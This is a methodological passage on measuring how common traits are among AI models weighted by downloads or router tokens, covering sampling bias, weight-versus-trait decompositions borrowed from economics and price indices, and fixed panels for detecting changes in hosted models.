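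Labelling errors could also distort estimates for rare traits. The researchers reviewed the annotators' work to keep accuracy above 90%. Video generators had 1.8% of downloads in 2025. If annotators had wrongly labelled models with 1% of the other downloads as video generators, those mistakes would account for more than half of that 1.8%.

### Lessons from apps and websites

*The App Sampling Problem for App Store Mining* (Martin, Harman and colleagues, 2015) compared apps with complete, partial and no review data. The groups differed significantly in price, rating and download rank, so averages from the apps with complete data would have misrepresented the others. Some correlations held in all three groups, which suggests that relationships between traits can be more reliable than estimates of how common each trait is.

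Only 67% of the models that Laufer and colleagues collected had a model card, so a survey that reads traits from these cards excludes about a third of the hub before any sampling begins. The researcher can at least compare models with and without cards on something known for both, such as downloads or upload date.

Ruth and colleagues found no natural cut-off between popular websites and the long tail. One site had 17% of page loads on Windows and the top million had more than 95%, so a study that counts those million sites equally is mostly about sites that people seldom visit. The choice of cut-off also changes the mix of sites. Video streaming made up more than 40% of the top ten sites by time spent but less than 10% of the top 10,000. The 200-model cut-off in the example above is similarly arbitrary, so a researcher should check whether the results change at 100 or 500.

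Global rankings can also miss sites that matter in one country. Of the sites in at least one country's top 1,000, 54% weren't in any other country's top 10,000. Ruth and colleagues suggest combining the global top 1,000 with each country's top 1,000, though they haven't tested whether this works better. A survey of models could similarly add the most downloaded models for each language or task. The sampling formula still works as long as each added model is selected with probability 1 and so represents only itself.

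Popularity lists can also be manipulated. *Tranco* (2018), a study of four website rankings, found that an attacker could trivially change which sites they contained. In the 300-model design, someone who faked enough downloads could put a model in the head. This would give the model a large weight in the download result but barely change the upload result.

Combining several lists doesn't remove a bias that they share. *Toppling Top Lists* (Ruth, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found that the odds of a popular adult site appearing in Alexa's ranking were only 0.27 times those of other popular sites, and still only 0.46 times in a ranking that blended Alexa's with two others. One likely reason is that people often visit adult sites in private browsing mode, which Alexa's data missed. Similarly, averaging Hugging Face and OpenRouter shares wouldn't show how much companies use models on their own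 servers, because neither source measures it.

The study's method could also help researchers choose between sources of weights for AI models. Ruth, Kumar and colleagues tested each ranking against traffic records from Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for about a quarter of top sites. They took the sites on each ranking that Cloudflare served and compared them with the same number of Cloudflare's most visited sites. The seven traffic measures they tried often gave different lists of the most popular sites, but every measure showed the same rankings to be most accurate, with Chrome's first.

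A company that hosts many open-weight models could likewise compare its own request records with the rankings from Hugging Face or OpenRouter. It wouldn't have to show outsiders its customers' data. In the Cloudflare study, the Stanford researchers wrote the analysis programs, and Cloudflare ran them and returned only summary results. The comparison would cover only the models that the company hosts. Cloudflare had the same limitation, because none of the ten most popular websites used its services.

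## How can a change in traits be told from a change in weights?

Suppose a survey finds that models with some trait handle 20% of a router's tokens, and a second survey a year later finds 50%. Customers may have switched to models that always had the trait, or the models they were already using may have acquired it. A regulator worried about the trait would respond differently in each case, but the two percentages don't show which happened.

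The parameters of an open-weight model stay the same after its developer publishes them. If the developer uploads new parameters under the old name, a researcher can treat them as a new model. The prevalence among open-weight models of a trait that depends only on the parameters, such as size, therefore changes only when models enter or leave the survey, or gain or lose share. Developers can, however, edit a model's licence and documentation at any time.

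A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. Li and colleagues compared the first week after some models appeared on the router AI Ping with the last week of their study, and found that several had begun to answer sooner. The hosts may have improved their systems, but customers may also have sent shorter requests in the last week, so the result could partly reflect a change in the mix of requests being averaged.

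### Splitting the change in two

First divide every weight by the total, so that the weights are shares that add up to 1. Write w1(i) and x1(i) for a model's share and trait in the first survey, and w2(i) and x2(i) for the second. The change in prevalence is:

ΔP = Σ [w2(i)x2(i) − w1(i)x1(i)]

For each model, the expression in brackets can be rewritten as:

w2x2 − w1x1 = (w2 − w1) × (x1 + x2)/2 + (w1 + w2)/2 × (x2 − x1)

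Multiplying out the right-hand side gives eight products. Four of them cancel, and the other four add up to the left-hand side. Adding up over all models gives:

ΔP = Σ Δw(i) × average x(i) + Σ average w(i) × Δx(i)

The first sum is the weight effect, which is zero if no model's share changes. The second is the trait effect, which is zero if no model's trait changes.

Economists use the same split to ask whether an industry became more productive because its firms improved or because the better firms gained market share. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) traces this version, which averages the two periods, to Griliches and Regev (1995). Evolutionary biologists have a related formula, the Price equation, which *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies to populations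 of trained models.

Here are two ways for prevalence to rise from 20% to 50% among three hosted models:

| | At the start | After customers switch to A | After B's host updates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% share, has the trait | 50% share, has the trait | 20% share, has the trait |
| Model B | 30% share, lacks it | 20% share, lacks it | 30% share, has the trait |
| Model C | 50% share, lacks it | 30% share, lacks it | 50% share, lacks it |
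| Prevalence | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Weight effect | | +30 points | 0 |
| Trait effect | | 0 | +30 points |

When customers switch to A, its share rises by 30 points and its trait value stays at 1, so the weight effect is 0.3 × 1. When B's host updates it, B's share stays at 30% and its trait value rises from 0 to 1, so the trait effect is also 0.3 × 1. B's customers get a model with the trait without choosing it.

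Traits and weights often change at the same time. Suppose B acquires the trait and its share also rises from 30% to 40%. B now adds 40 points to the prevalence, and the formula assigns 35 to the trait effect and 5 to the weight effect. Ten of the 40 points exist only because both changed, and the formula divides them equally between the two effects. Another method that Melitz and Polanec describe reports such points separately. Neither method is more correct, so a researcher should state which one a survey uses.

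### Models in only one survey

A new model has no trait value in the first survey, and a discontinued one has none in the second. If the trait can't change, the researcher can use the one known value for both dates, so the model contributes only to the weight effect.

This gives the right total but misrepresents how new models affect prevalence. A new model adds its whole share if it has the trait and zero if it doesn't. New models therefore never seem to lower the prevalence, even if the trait is much rarer among them than among older models.

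Melitz and Polanec solve this by comparing new and discontinued firms with those that continue. For models, let S1 and S2 be the prevalence among continuing models in each survey, using shares within that group. N is the prevalence among new models, which have a share n of the second survey's total, and G is the prevalence among models that have gone, which had a share g of the first. Then:

P1 = S1 + g(G − S1)

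P2 = S2 + n(N − S2)

Subtracting one from the other gives:

ΔP = (S2 − S1) + n(N − S2) + g(S1 − G)

The three terms are the contributions of continuing, new and discontinued models. The researcher can then split S2 − S1 into a weight effect and a trait effect.

Suppose updates by hosts raise the prevalence among continuing models from 20% to 50%. New models take 40% of tokens, the prevalence among them is also 50%, and no models leave. New models contribute nothing under this formula, because the result would be 50% without them. The Griliches and Regev method compares them with the average of the two surveys, 35%, so it attributes 0.4 × 15 = 6 points to them. Melitz and Polanec found that such errors accounted for up to 10 percentage points of productivity growth in Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000.

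### Fixed, current and chained weights

Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem, because households change what they buy while prices change. *CPI Theory Chapter 1 Introduction* (2023) describes two simple solutions. A Laspeyres index prices the old basket of goods at both dates, and a Paasche index prices the current basket at both dates. The chapter treats the two baskets as equally representative and suggests a symmetric average of the results, such as the Fisher index, which is their geometric average.

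The same choice arises when measuring a trait effect. Suppose a host adds a filter that makes model B refuse many requests, and B's share falls from 30% to 10% as customers leave. The change to B raises the prevalence of refusal by 30 points using the old shares and by 10 points using the current ones. The average, 20 points, is the trait effect in the formula above.

Statistics Canada (2021) reports that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Canadians spent less on things that were getting cheaper, such as hotels and clothing, and more on food and cleaning products, whose prices were rising faster than average. An experimental index that accounted for this shift showed slightly higher inflation than the official index, whose basket was based on 2017 spending patterns.

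Fixed weights keep the first survey's shares for every later survey, so any change in the result must come from the traits. This makes the series easy to interpret, but it hides every shift in use and gives new models no weight. If the models are open-weight and the trait depends only on their parameters, the result never changes, whatever people switch to. The weights can also go out of date quickly. In Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data, weights fixed in January 2025 would still give Meta's models 37.4% a year later, when none of them was in the top ten.

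Most published series weight each period by its own shares. This describes use at the time but combines the effects of changes in weights and changes in traits. A researcher can isolate the trait effect by applying the current shares to both periods, but this requires knowing how today's models behaved at the earlier date. New models did not exist then, and a researcher usually can't test a hosted model as it was before an update. Using current shares also hides the effect of changes that drove customers away. If B had lost all its customers after adding the filter, its weight would be zero and the filter would seem to have had no effect.

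A chained series measures the change from each period to the next, using the shares for those two periods, and adds up the changes. The researcher can add new models once they have been tested twice. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2021) describes the choice between chained and fixed-base price indices as a trade-off between representativeness and transitivity. A transitive series gives the same result whether one adds up the changes or compares the first and last periods directly.

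Chained series can fail this test badly. Suppose the trait is answering dangerous requests, and a hosted model with a 10% share goes through the following changes:

| Month | What happens | Share | Has the trait | Trait effect | Weight effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | 10% | no | | |
| 2 | The host removes a filter | 10% | yes | +10 | 0 |
| 3 | Customers move to the model | 50% | yes | 0 | +40 |
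| 4 | The host restores the filter | 50% | no | −50 | 0 |
| 5 | Those customers leave | 10% | no | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | −40 | +40 |

By month 5 everything is as it was in month 1, so a direct comparison of the two months gives zero for both effects. The chained totals are −40 and +40 points. Each monthly step is accurate, but the totals don't describe any lasting change.

### Why did available training data become rarer?

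Longpre and colleagues published the best-known series of this kind, which covers training data. Models with disclosed and available training data received 79.3% of downloads up to 2022, 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and 39.8% in 2025.

Annotators gave each model a single label, and the researchers applied it to downloads from every period. When individual models are the units, the trait effect is therefore zero by construction, and the entire 39.5-point fall is a weight effect. In the revised paper, Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed past changes in what developers disclosed. If a developer removed a list of training data in 2024, the model would also count as undisclosed in 2022. The series therefore can't show whether any existing model became less transparent.

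The fall could come from new models or from shifts in downloads between older ones. The paper doesn't state whether its one-year window applies to this series. If it did, every model counted in 2025 would date from 2024 or later, so no model from the first period could remain.

The table that contains the training-data series probably counts downloads of much older models too, not just those created in the year to August 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 together had 3.8% of downloads among models created in that year. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Yet in the table, all mixture-of-experts models combined have only 1.6% of 2025 downloads. The share could also be low because annotators missed some mixture-of-experts designs, but that is less likely.

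The same table divides downloads among ten types of model, such as text generators and audio models, so types can serve as the units instead. Between the first period and 2023, models that classify text or turn it into numbers fell from 75.2% of downloads to 28.5%, while image generators rose from 0.3% to 27.9%. This shift alone could explain the 20.8-point fall in available training data. For example, if the rate was 90% for those text models and 47% for all others in both periods, the overall figure would have fallen from 79% to 59%. These two rates are invented, because the paper doesn't give transparency by type.

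The change in the mix of model types can't explain all of the further 18.7-point fall from 2023 to 2025. If every type had kept its 2023 rate, the new mix would have lowered the overall figure by at most about 16.5 points. A drop that large is very unlikely, because it would require every text and image embedding model to have available training data, and no text generator, audio model or video generator to have any. Much of the later fall probably happened because developers disclosed less training data for newer models than for older models of the same type. Some of it may also come from the annotators' rule of ignoring a base model's training data when labelling a derivative. This rule affects quantized models, whose share of downloads rose by 11.1 percentage points over the same two years.

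Outsiders can't fully separate these causes because the public dataset starts in February 2025 and lacks the earlier download data needed to see which models lost share between 2022 and 2025.

A researcher may still be able to measure the contribution of new models, because the term n(N − S2) equals P2 − S2 and so needs only data from the later period. They could use the file of all downloads that Longpre and colleagues released to calculate the 2025 prevalence for all labelled models, and again for only those from 2022 or earlier. If prevalence among the older models were 75%, new models would account for about 35 points of the fall, and changes among the older ones for about 4. The result would be approximate, because the public counts include repeated downloads that the paper's figures exclude.

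### When the measurement changes

A series can also shift because researchers or websites change how they count. Lambert and Brand use scores from Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. On 19 May 2025, Arena made its adjustment for writing style the default, and Lambert and Brand raised all earlier scores by 59.2 points to match. Without this correction, models would have seemed to improve by that amount overnight. Adding the same number to every earlier score is accurate only if the new rule raised every model's score equally.

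Lambert and Brand also never let a region's best Arena score fall in their chart, because scores fluctuate slightly by chance. This removes small false declines but would hide a real one too.

Switching sources can create a much larger false change. Longpre and colleagues found a Chinese share of 17.1% for the year to August 2025, and Praas and colleagues reported 45% from the public dashboard in December. In a series that joined these two figures, China would appear to gain 28 points in four months. Joining filtered to unfiltered downloads, as Lambert and Brand do, can also change a trend's slope at the date of the join.

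When a counting rule changes, the best remedy is to apply both the old and new rules to the same period. Any difference between the results must come from the rule change. The researcher can then publish both figures for that period and start a new line in the chart instead of guessing at a correction.

Sometimes the count is accurate but the population behind it has changed. Suppose models with a trait handle 20% of a router's tokens, and then a large application joins the router and sends all its requests to one of those models. If the application accounts for 20% of the new total, the prevalence becomes:

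0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 100% = 36%

No existing customer has switched models, and no model has changed. The application's users may have been using the same model through another service the month before, in which case worldwide use hasn't changed either. The formula for new and discontinued models can also be applied to customers instead of models, and would then attribute all 16 points to the new customer. This requires the router's figures for individual applications.

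A free promotion produces a real weight effect, but one that may disappear when the offer ends.

### A fixed panel and a second set of weights

The most direct way to detect changes in traits is to test the same hosted models in every survey, with the same prompts and settings, and to record each host separately.

The panel should also include a few open-weight models that the researcher has downloaded and runs on the same software each time. These act as controls because their parameters can't change. If the measured refusal rate rises by 10 points for a hosted model and by 8 points for the controls, most of the hosted model's rise probably comes from a change in the test, perhaps because a new grader counts more answers as refusals.

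Small tests can show a change by chance when the model hasn't changed. If a model refuses half of all requests and two surveys each test it on 100 new prompts, their results will often differ by several points, and the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 points. Reusing the same prompts reduces this error because some prompts are always more likely to be refused than others. But developers may train their models on prompts that become public, so it is safer to keep some private.

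A fixed panel of models becomes less representative as customers move to new ones. The researcher can add popular new models at each survey while continuing to test the old ones. A model's first test provides a starting value, so only later tests can contribute to the trait effect. If a host withdraws a model, the researcher should record it as discontinued rather than carry forward its last result.

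Another check is to report the results both weighted by tokens and with each model counted equally. For the three models in the earlier table, the token-weighted prevalence rises from 20% to 50% whether customers switch to model A or the host of model B updates it. With equal weights, the prevalence stays at 33% in the first case but rises to 67% in the second. An increase that appears only in the token-weighted result therefore points to a shift in use.

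This comparison works only for models that appear in both surveys. If developers upload thousands of derivatives with the trait, the unweighted prevalence across a whole hub will rise even though no existing model has changed. Melitz and Polanec likewise separate out firms that enter or leave the market before comparing the unweighted average with the part that depends on market share.

The researcher should also publish each model's share and test result for every period, including those of models that later disappear. Other people can then recalculate the series with fixed, current or chained weights, which isn't possible from a table of overall percentages.
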